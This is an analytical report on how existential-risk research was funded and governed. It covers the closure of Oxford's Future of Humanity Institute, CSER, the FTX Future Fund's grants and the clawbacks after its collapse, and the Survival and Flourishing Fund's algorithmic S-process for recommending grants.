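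To save FHI, senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford, and the other plans failed. Late in 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who had come for his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

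### Why Oxford closed it

The university has given almost no public explanation. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure after doing so. In another, in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Neither statement explained the freeze that had already emptied the institute. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the 1996 email had played no part.

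FHI's staff mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg's report describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom spoke of pressure to conform. But Sandberg admits that FHI neglected university politics and badly misjudged several of its messages to other parts of Oxford. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes him comparing FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole in a coral reef.

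Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once managed FHI's administration, was blunter, writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the official monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure. The official later worked on a bank holiday to help a researcher's wife with a visa problem. This suggests the conflict was avoidable in the early years, although it may not have been by 2020.

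The Global Priorities Institute studied similarly broad questions in the same faculty and building, had some of the same funders, and kept hiring during FHI's freeze. A general pause during the pandemic therefore cannot explain the freeze, and neither can a simple dislike of effective altruist money. But the institute's work also looked more like ordinary academic philosophy, so the comparison can't show whether the faculty objected more to how FHI behaved or to what it studied.

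Open Philanthropy's money probably made the conflict worse. It paid for rapid growth at FHI, which already annoyed its host faculty. FHI grew to about 40 staff, most of them not philosophers, and became larger than the faculty. A funder planning to quadruple an institute's budget might first have asked whether the host could cope.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Tallinn has also supported it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

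The Future of Life Institute, where CSER co-founder Tallinn is a board member, later recommended a grant of $1 million. The institute's *University of Cambridge* says its support paid for a five-year post for CSER's next director, the historian Matthew Connelly, who was due to start in July 2023. It also says CSER could not have recruited a director without this help.

CSER also receives public money. In April 2026 it advertised a research job on Evidence Exchange, a programme to help civil servants and the public use academic research. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) names UKRI, the British government's research funding body, as the programme's funder. The Leverhulme Trust funds the neighbouring Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER helped to establish. Both centres have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology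 and Humanity since 2023.

By 2026 CSER had also become part of the university's ordinary teaching. Its director is now Sonja Amadae, a professor, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* advertised a post combining research at CSER with teaching on a master's course. Having students to teach and examine gives Cambridge a reason to keep CSER even if a donor leaves. Oxford lacked that reason to keep FHI because FHI's staff did not have to teach.

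The people who ran CSER had less freedom than Bostrom had at FHI. When Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI to become CSER's founding executive director, a board of professors was already in place. Most of them had not worked on existential risk, and their views differed considerably from his. In 2015 he thought of resigning because he had so little influence over CSER's intellectual direction, but Bostrom, who never had to share control of FHI's research in this way, persuaded him to stay.

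### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, who had been a research scholar at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, published *Democratising Risk*, a criticism of the whole field of existential-risk research. They argued that the field's existing methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger.

Cremer and Kemp argued that defining existential risk requires some view of what a good future would be, because the definition depends on what would count as a loss of humanity's prospects. They thought the most influential work took this view from a small group that favoured radical technological progress and gave enormous weight to people who might live in the distant future. Most of humanity has never agreed to these values, yet they affect which risks researchers rank highest and what emergency measures seem justified. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider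 range of values and more democratic ways of making such judgments.

They also connected this narrowness to money. Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) describes existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" (effective altruists). If the same movement supplies the donors, researchers and reviewers, a critic has few other sources of funding, collaboration or review.

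The paper's authors thought its reception proved their point. In a post published with it, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, they said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. Senior scholars had warned them privately that criticising central figures could cost them grants from effective altruist funders, including Open Philanthropy, and some of these scholars had tried to stop publication. The authors said they did not know whether the fear of losing funding was justified.

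Other researchers disputed that effective altruism punishes its critics. One, who had published a substantial criticism of GiveWell, called the movement unusually open to criticism and asked who else had suffered serious consequences. Critics replied that this researcher was well known, worked at a central organisation and held mostly orthodox views, which made such criticism easier to accept. They added that there will be few examples if people are too frightened to publish.

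Funders' assurances did little to settle the matter. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique and very not open to others*, a post by anonymous critics, argued that a promise not to penalise dissent is hard to trust when grantmakers have similar backgrounds and fund few unorthodox projects. In 2025, Open Philanthropy called for more donors, coming close to agreeing with the critics on the narrower question of funding concentration.

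The account is good evidence that some researchers feared the funders, because its authors put their names to it and had little to gain by inventing it. It is much weaker evidence that funders would have retaliated, because the warnings came from colleagues and the authors did not identify a grant they had lost. CSER's later history counts somewhat against retaliation. The Future of Life Institute funded CSER's director after the paper appeared, though it was not the funder named in the warnings, and *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list published by CSaP, another Cambridge centre, includes Kemp as a research associate.

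Such fear can narrow research even if no funder retaliates. Open Philanthropy could have reduced it by deliberately funding some of its critics, which would have reassured researchers more than a promise would.

### Whether donors or universities had more effect

Oxford gave FHI's unusual subjects academic respectability for 19 years, and for most of that time it let Bostrom choose the research questions. It also kept the institute's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, out of its governance, which should reassure anyone worried about donors running universities. Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI about $20 million but could not obtain an exemption from the faculty's rules.

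But Oxford's use of its power mainly reduced the amount of research that FHI could do. The university did not use it to broaden the research or to test the assumptions that Cremer and Kemp attacked. The forecasting project, the missing cohorts of scholars and the unspent grant were losses that had little to do with academic standards.

Bostrom and his colleagues seem to have influenced FHI's choice of topics more than donors or Oxford did, except in the early work for the EU and Amlin. Open Philanthropy influenced which of those topics grew, especially AI governance and biosecurity. After 2020, Oxford had more effect on the research than any donor, because it decided whether FHI would have researchers. The AI governance team avoided FHI's closure by leaving Oxford three years earlier.

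## The FTX Future Fund: fast grants and what its collapse cost recipients

Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, spent most of 2022 running a much faster fund. The money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who at 20 had decided to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible to donate it. He worked as a trader, started the trading firm Alameda Research and then founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that his fortune was at one point estimated at more than $22 billion.

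In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), published at the end of February, the FTX Future Fund promised at least $100 million that year and said it could spend up to $1 billion. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and was interested in economic growth, better institutions and effective altruism itself as well as AI safety and pandemics. Beckstead was chief executive, and the rest of the team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million.

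### Three ways of giving money away

The fund's staff treated 2022 as a test of methods they could one day use for much larger sums. In its first public update, in June, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Method | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led grants | 25 | $73m | $2.9m |
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26m | $377,000 |

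The fund's open call gave people three weeks to apply and received more than 1,700 applications. The fund decided on most of them within about two weeks and funded 4%. The staff had hoped to attract technology founders who were new to the field, but most of the good applications came from people who already worked in it or belonged to the effective altruism community. One reader replied that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to hear about the fund and design a project. This objection is fair, so the open call showed little about whether such founders exist.

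In the regranting programme, more than 100 people had their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Another 50 or more could recommend grants but had no budget. The staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. They took less than 24 hours to approve $175,000 for Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley whose paper on the Biological Weapons Convention a regrantor had admired. Leach had a job offer from a law firm but went into biosecurity policy instead.

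The staff liked regranting best. Most of the projects it found were new to them, and it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. They also reported that about 80% of the money went to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor. They meant this as evidence that regrantors wasted little, but it also suggests that regrantors found new recipients more often than they brought in different views of what was worth funding. The fund gave regrantors little reason to disagree with its staff, because it paid them partly according to whether it later funded the projects they had started.

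The staff's own 25 grants made up 55% of the total, though the staff expected the best of them to get money from someone else anyway. The largest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, to make its own grants, and the next was about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Longview's website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers, as Kahn pointed out. The fund's own staff therefore had a conflict of interest in its biggest grant, although the fund screened regrantors' proposals for such conflicts.

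AI projects received $20 million, less than either effective altruism ($34 million) or work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, got $5 million, and the mathematician Lionel Levine got $1.5 million for alignment research at Cornell. SecureBio received $1.2 million, partly for work on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Among rationality groups, the fund gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer programme to talented teenagers, and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone's total from FTX later reached about $4 million.

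All these verdicts on the three methods came within four months of the launch, when hardly any project could have produced results. They are useful evidence about how much staff time each method took and who applied, but not about whether the grants did any good. The staff planned a more systematic review after the regranting trial ended in October.

### The collapse

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them because it had let Alameda use the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same week. In a statement Kahn quotes, they said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

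Some recipients did not know whether they could pay their rent or whether their organisation still existed. The news organisation ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant for pandemic reporting from Bankman-Fried's family foundation when it learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. It promised to continue the reporting with other money. A recipient with a binding agreement could claim the unpaid part from the bankrupt company, but would have to wait alongside other creditors and might get nothing. Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply to it.

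The collapse also contributed to closures for reasons beyond money. In March 2023, Lightcone closed an office it ran in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. Some 500 to 600 people had used the office, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had already doubted whether enlarging this community was good for the world. He wrote in Lightcone's published explanation that FTX had given those doubts "a substantial boost".

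### How a bankrupt donor can take a gift back

When a company goes bankrupt, a court oversees how its remaining assets are collected and divided among its creditors. FTX's creditors included the customers who had lost access to their deposits. An owner who expects bankruptcy might first give the company's money to friends or favourite causes, so American law lets the bankrupt estate recover some payments made before the bankruptcy, a process called clawback.

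One rule reaches back 90 days, in this case to the middle of August 2022. It is mainly for insolvent companies that pay some creditors ahead of others, and lawyers disagreed about how well it fitted charitable grants. Another rule covers fraudulent transfers and reaches back two years. Under this rule, the estate can win even if the recipient was entirely innocent. It must prove either that the company made the payment with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and got much less than fair value for its money.

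This is why a gift is harder to defend than a payment for services. If FTX paid a lawyer $10,000 for advice worth $10,000, it got equal value in return. A charity that spends a $10,000 gift from FTX on AI safety research may benefit the world, but FTX's creditors still have $10,000 less. Some people suggested that FTX got a better reputation in exchange for its gifts. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because a court looks at whether the money available to creditors shrank.

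The estate can also pursue anyone to whom the first recipient passed the money. It cannot recover from those who gave something of value in return, in good faith and without knowing about the problem, so a charity's employees and suppliers are fairly safe. A smaller charity that got its grant through a larger one has a weaker defence, because it too received a gift.

Congress gave charities some protection in the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998. The act covers gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, and larger gifts if they are consistent with the donor's past giving. It applies only to gifts from individuals and excludes gifts made with intent to defraud creditors. It therefore did not protect grants from FTX's companies, which may also have been made with that intent.

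Habryka thought the act would be much better if it also covered gifts from companies and foundations. Another participant replied that this would not have helped in a case like FTX's, because of the exception for intended fraud. They also thought it would be unreasonable to protect nearly as much money as the Future Fund had been giving away. They had already objected to a very short look-back period for charities, since a company that knew it was failing could then rush its money to them. These objections are persuasive, because Lightcone received all its FTX money within about seven months, and a law generous enough to protect that money would have protected almost any last-minute gift.

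Suppose a charity received $1 million from FTX in March 2022 and had spent $700,000 of it by November. In a clawback, the estate can demand the whole $1 million, and having spent the money on good work is no defence. To repay it all, the charity must find $700,000 from its reserves or from other donors, who end up paying for work that FTX was supposed to fund. If it settles for half, it still needs $200,000 on top of the $300,000 it has left. Legal fees equal to 15% of the original grant would raise that shortfall to $350,000.

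Now suppose the charity's only other asset is $100,000 in savings. Even if the estate won in court, it could collect at most $400,000, less whatever the charity spent on lawyers, so both sides have a reason to settle early. The charity's staff can keep the salaries they earned from the $700,000.

### Who paid the money back

In December 2023, the British and American charities of Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled for a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* states that all of this money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. That assurance mattered because people would hesitate to give if they thought their money might go to FTX's creditors.

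The estate spent less effort on small recipients. A commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes*, a forum thread, pointed to settlement papers saying that suing many of the smaller groups funded through Effective Ventures would have been uneconomical. In 2024 a court-appointed examiner reviewed the estate's wider effort to recover donations. *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary from Open Philanthropy's legal team, says FTX's companies had made over 1,200 charitable donations. The estate's lawyers began with the largest and had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them.

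CFAR and Lightcone did not settle with the FTX estate in time to avoid a lawsuit. PacerMonitor's court docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the estate sued on 13 May 2024. CFAR was a defendant because Lightcone was one of its projects and was not a separate legal entity when it received the grants. The estate sought about $5 million, made up of roughly $4 million in grants and a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid on a property for Lightcone. The sale had closed a week before the bankruptcy, and the company holding the deposit then could not find anyone at FTX to return it to. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the deposit.

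By the time of the bankruptcy, Lightcone had spent almost all its grants, mostly on the Berkeley office and on running LessWrong. It offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of its cash and other assets, and Habryka said the estate refused without a counter-offer. He admitted ignoring some of the estate's messages in 2023. Every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, but he came to think waiting was a mistake. He had asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing debts.

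The dispute was over by the end of 2024. Lightcone reported that it had returned around half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% of the original amount on legal fees. Habryka had spent most of his energy that year on the case. Jaan Tallinn and an organisation linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what the fund's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until he had recouped $1.29 million, so money that would have paid for future work went to FTX's creditors.

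Lightcone repaid a smaller share than Effective Ventures, probably because it had less money available rather than a better legal case. Effective Ventures still had some of FTX's money and donors willing to cover the rest, while Lightcone had neither until Tallinn stepped in. Charities that had spent their grants slowly were better able to return them, but the Future Fund had encouraged recipients to spend quickly.

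The estate also pursued other kinds of recipient. In October 2024 it settled with Evolve Bank and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for about $21 million in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). Evolve's share was $12.77 million, leaving roughly $8 million for the foundation. In July 2025 the estate agreed to drop six lawsuits over about $28.75 million in political donations, according to Wittenberg's *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (2025).

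Most small recipients never had to pay. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, another post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, explained that the estate had until November 2024 to start new claims. After that, a recipient was probably safe unless the estate had already sued or the recipient had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A letter demanding money did not extend it. Recipients abroad could still face claims under local law, and one in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain of being safe.

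These people then had to decide whether it was right to keep the money. One recipient, whose grant had probably been too small for the estate to pursue, gave all of it to global health and poverty charities. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes how its writer, who had a grant to find and train research analysts, waited two years for the estate to ask for it back and received only one message, which looked like a scam. By then the moral case for returning the money to customers was weaker than in 2022, because the estate had recovered enough to repay most of them the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, with interest. However, many coins had since risen well above their price at that time.

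### What people could have known

Recipients had no realistic way to discover the fraud. FTX was a private company, and professional investors with far more access to its accounts had put large sums into it. Bankman-Fried had no criminal record, unlike Jeffrey Epstein, whose conviction MIRI could have looked up. An independent inquiry by the law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures hired, found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the crimes. Mintz's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents.

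But that was a narrow question, as Effective Ventures acknowledged, and it did not publish the detailed findings because of confidentiality and legal privilege. People could have had good reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried without knowing that he was stealing. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that several people had warned leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill, about him from 2018 onwards, after a dispute over how he ran Alameda drove out much of its early staff. The early warnings, made before FTX existed, were about his honesty and his management. A charity should consider both before it lets one man pay for a large part of its work.

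At least one organisation turned the Future Fund down. The trustees of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, refused its offer of $7.5 million after carrying out due diligence. Our World in Data's director, Max Roser, did not tell Kahn what the checks had found, and the trustees may have just disliked the terms or the cryptocurrency industry. Still, their refusal shows that it was possible to investigate such an offer and say no.

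There were other reasons for caution. In 2020 American prosecutors had charged Ben Delo, the cryptocurrency donor who was to have helped fund Open Philanthropy's last large grant to MIRI, over his company's weak anti-money-laundering controls. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued that MacAskill had learned little from this and kept promoting Bankman-Fried. Some FTX grants came from Alameda or other companies instead of the FTX Foundation. During the open call, a university administrator reported that they could not confirm the foundation's charitable status. These signs would have justified more questions but not an accusation, since a new foundation may have untidy paperwork for innocent reasons.

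The Future Fund's team had more opportunity than its recipients to ask these questions. MacAskill was personally close to Bankman-Fried, and recipients could reasonably assume that he and Beckstead had checked where the money came from. If many recipients relied on the same few people, hundreds of separate decisions to accept a grant involved very little scrutiny overall.

Recipients could also have prepared for the loss of a donor without suspecting fraud, since an honest cryptocurrency company can fail too. The Centre for Effective Altruism's British filings had already listed "loss of major donors" and damage to its reputation as significant risks. The sensible response to those risks was to put some of the money aside.

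### Reputation, reserves and the search for other donors

MacAskill said he had been deceived, and wrote that he was ashamed if people's goodwill towards his ideas had helped to launder fraud. He pointed out that he had previously written against the idea that good ends justify harmful means. Dustin Moskovitz, by then the movement's most important remaining donor, said that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical conduct or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that both were bad.

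Web traffic is one rough measure of the damage. Lightcone reported in 2024 that activity had fallen on practically every site close to effective altruism after FTX collapsed. LessWrong seemed to have suffered much less than the EA Forum or 80,000 Hours, which outsiders identify more closely with the movement. This is consistent with damage to the movement's reputation. But the launch of ChatGPT, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, brought many new readers to LessWrong, so the two effects are hard to separate. People may also stay away from a website because there is less money to apply for, whatever they think of its ideas.

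The collapse led Effective Ventures to tighten its checks on donors, and it also expanded its legal staff. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* reported that the UK's Charity Commission had been investigating it. Effective Ventures then decided to split up over one to two years, with the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects becoming separate charities. The shared structure had made it easy to start new projects, but a claim over one project's grants could threaten money meant for the others. CFAR had the same problem when the estate sued it over grants for Lightcone.

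These groups became independent without gaining larger reserves or more donors. At the end of 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's planned spending. The Future Fund had briefly given organisations another place to apply if Open Philanthropy turned them down. After it collapsed, many depended more heavily on Moskovitz and Tallinn than at the start of 2022.

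## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: dividing one donor's money by algorithm

Many groups depended more heavily on Jaan Tallinn after FTX failed. In 2020 he had pledged to give away a minimum amount each year through 2024. The minimum for 2024 was $42 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had funded $51 million of grants, plus $2 million of overheads and software for philanthropy.

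His published priorities are mostly about restraining AI. But for much of his giving he relies on recommenders, part-time evaluators whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings together for a few months at a time. The fund treats his priorities as a guide, and recommenders sometimes support work outside them.

The fund grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the researcher Andrew Critch founded in 2017 to help other groups in the field. Tallinn had given BERI more than $7 million by July 2022, according to the forum page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI used his money to make grants to organisations until 2019, when it announced in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* that Critch would oversee the transfer of this work. The new fund took over part of the grantmaking and held its first round at the end of that year.

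The fund recommends grants, which other entities pay, and holds no money itself. Survival and Flourishing Corp, whose main client is Tallinn, manages the software.

| Year | Total of the fund's rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0m |
| 2020 | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $42.3m |
| 2024 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $34.9m |

The figures up to 2024 are sums of the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million in grants organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Every round from the second half of 2022 to 2025 gave more than the fund had estimated. Tallinn can allow this because he settles the budget only at the end of each round.

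### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for simulation, because the software simulates what would happen if the donor trusted different people with different amounts. The fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Critch, Tallinn, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, Kevin Arlin and Jason Moggridge.

An applicant usually first needs a speculation grant, a quick payment from one of the fund's regrantors, who are called speculators and are chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. A recommender can admit an application that no speculator backed, but this is rare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only applications that were evaluated, so it does not show an applicant's chance of getting that far.

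The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders for the round. Each recommender estimates how much good an additional dollar would do for each applicant. The first dollars may keep a project alive and later ones usually matter less, so the estimates form a falling curve. In 2021, recommenders drew each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bent in between.

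Those settings rewarded applicants who asked for a lot. The default curve was a straight line. Suppose an applicant's first dollar scores 10 and the recommender can get a score of 4 elsewhere. The applicant then receives money until its score falls to 4, which happens 60% of the way along the line. If the recommender thinks the applicant could use $200,000, the applicant gets $120,000. If the applicant can make a plausible case for $400,000, it gets $240,000, even though the recommender values its work no more than before.

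The recommenders meet several times, question one another and revise their curves. The software then divides the money by having them take turns. At each turn, a recommender gives to whichever remaining opportunity they value most, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times. In 2021, the software allocated $1,000 per turn.

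In an invented example with larger sums, recommenders A and B each have three units of $100,000 to distribute among applicants X, Y and Z. The table shows how much each recommender values an applicant's first, second and third unit, and what each applicant receives if A goes first.

| Applicant | A's values | B's values | Average | Result of turn-taking | Result of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
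| X | 10, 9, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 5.5, 5 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Y | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 3 | 4, 3.5, 1.5 | $200,000 | nothing |

With turn-taking, A gives all three units to X. B gives two units to Z and the last to Y, because B values Y's first unit at 6 and a third unit for Z at only 3. If A and B instead averaged their values and funded the six best units, all the money would go to X and Y, because averaging with A's zeros would halve B's values for Z.

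Open Philanthropy's committee for MIRI's later grants used a third method, averaging the amounts its members proposed. If each controlled the full $600,000, A would split it equally between X and Y, and B between Y and Z. Averaging those proposals gives Y $300,000 and X and Z $150,000 each.

Tallinn has curves too, but his show how much he wants to rely on each recommender. He can change them during the round, adjust the final amounts, and make grants outside the process's recommendations.

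### One convinced recommender is enough

The fund intends this result. It says the S-process generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite all of them.

The rule works well for good projects that most people undervalue. Suppose each of 12 recommenders has a 20% chance of seeing the merit of an odd but excellent project. If they judge independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them will see it, but less than a 1% chance that a majority will. The rule also helps harmful projects in the same way. If each recommender has a 5% chance of wrongly loving one, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will.

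Discussion should reduce that second number, since an enthusiast who hears a good objection may change their mind. Objectors have little influence through the algorithm itself. In 2021 recommenders could not give a project a negative value, so one they considered dangerous scored the same as one they considered useless. An objector could keep a grant off the public list, but the applicant still got the money. That year's recommenders unanimously gave up even this power, because they thought people would assume they endorsed every grant they had not blocked.

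In 2025 the fund combined turn-taking with averaging. Twelve recommenders took part in one round worth $34.92 million, and the software added a simulated recommender whose values were the average of theirs. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the simulated recommender directed $3.58 million. FAR.AI received $919,000 in total, including $676,000 from the simulated recommender, which suggests that many recommenders liked it moderately.

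MIRI got $1,607,000, none of it from the average recommender's allocation. It may have been the favourite of just one or two recommenders. But its supporters may also have already given it as much as the average recommender would have, so the others did not necessarily dislike it.

Recommenders can now publicly disown a grant, and in 2025 at least two of them disowned the $667,000 grant to the company Ovelle Bio. Averaging did not prevent the grant either, since $108,000 of it came from the simulated recommender.

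The money has also become scarcer relative to the number of good applicants, which changes the rule's effect. In 2021 the fund had so much money that any single recommender would have returned a substantial part of it, and an applicant needed only to persuade one recommender that a grant was better than nothing. By 2025 Tallinn was calling the fund's money "ridiculously contested", and an applicant now needs a recommender to prefer it to many others.

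### Tracks and matching pledges

In 2025, six recommenders served on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track for work that uses AI to empower disadvantaged people, and three on a Freedom Track for work against the concentration of power.

| Track | Recommenders | Estimate | Amount directed | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
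| Fairness | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |

A Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as a Fairness recommender. The most likely reason is Tallinn's preferences, since he decides how much to rely on each recommender, but the Fairness recommenders may also have found less they wanted to fund. The track names are a poor guide to who received the money, because recommenders could fund applications from any track. Projects aimed only at freedom received just $1.11 million.

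Most of the money in every track went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside count based on the websites of 89 recipients, put AI's share at 86% and biosecurity's at 7%. So the recommenders differed largely over which AI projects to fund.

About $9.7 million of the round consisted of matching pledges, which were new that year. Tallinn described them as an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely. Applicants could ignore the offer, but the algorithm, which counted the outside money they would have to raise, favoured those who accepted. Each participant chose a deadline and a matching rate. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 for every dollar it raised, so it needed $90,000 from others to claim its $270,000. FAR.AI chose 25 cents for every dollar and needed almost $2.9 million to claim $719,000.

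The boost therefore seems to favour groups that already expect money from elsewhere. FAR.AI had several large funders and could probably meet its target without persuading anyone new. MIRI's grant is a better example of how matching can help. Most of it was a dollar-for-dollar pledge, and MIRI's appeal that winter attracted many new donors, though some of them would presumably have given without a match.

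### Recommenders with a stake in the result

Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025 ran MIRI: Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president.

In 2021 the fund's recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start, and the group voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation concerned, but could not join other discussions about it or fund it. Mowshowitz reports that the core process has not changed since then, apart from a new preliminary stage.

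The 2025 figures are consistent with Bourgon and Soares having followed that rule. MIRI received $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, which had four other recommenders. So the two leaders probably directed no money to their own employer.

Recusal has limits in such a small field, though. Bourgon and Soares still helped decide what MIRI's competitors received. They also spent the round working with the people judging MIRI, and it is harder to criticise a colleague's organisation than a stranger's. MIRI was also due to receive half of a $593,000 grant for the Eisenstat Research Program, to which Main Track recommenders contributed $251,000. The benefit to MIRI was small because the money was for the programme, not MIRI's general use, but a rule about funding one's own organisation might not cover such a grant.

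An applicant who knows exactly how the S-process turns curves into grants also has an advantage, and recusal cannot remove it. Habryka helped develop the process and was a recommender in 2021. His organisation, Lightcone, received $1,311,000 in 2025, though he was not among the recommenders named that year.

Outsiders cannot check all the conflicts of interest, because three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. One of them was on the Freedom Track and helped direct $13.99 million with only two colleagues. Anonymity protects recommenders from lobbying and from the resentment of people they turn down. The fund could keep their names private and still publish, for each grant, how many recommenders had withdrawn from the decision.

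No recusal rule applies to Tallinn, who makes the final decision on every grant. He sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute and is an investor in Anthropic, and some of the groups he funds scrutinise AI companies.

### The 2026 round

In 2026 the number of proposals rose from about 120 to about 200, and reviewing them became difficult. A Main Track recommender described the experience in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours' work, which allows at most nine minutes per proposal. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, or at most 24 seconds each. The recommender thought they had not read any application in full. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and the software sometimes deleted their notes.

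Some recommenders also drew curves that did not match their opinions. One person's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and they changed some of the curves when the critic objected. Such errors matter more here than in an ordinary committee because the software turns the curves directly into sums of money. Someone who thought they might be that person replied that the figures had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

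Another complaint was that recommenders paid too little attention to what other funders would do. If Good Ventures would pay all of a group's costs, a grant from Tallinn may just let Good Ventures pay less. The money would do more good at a group that Good Ventures won't fund.

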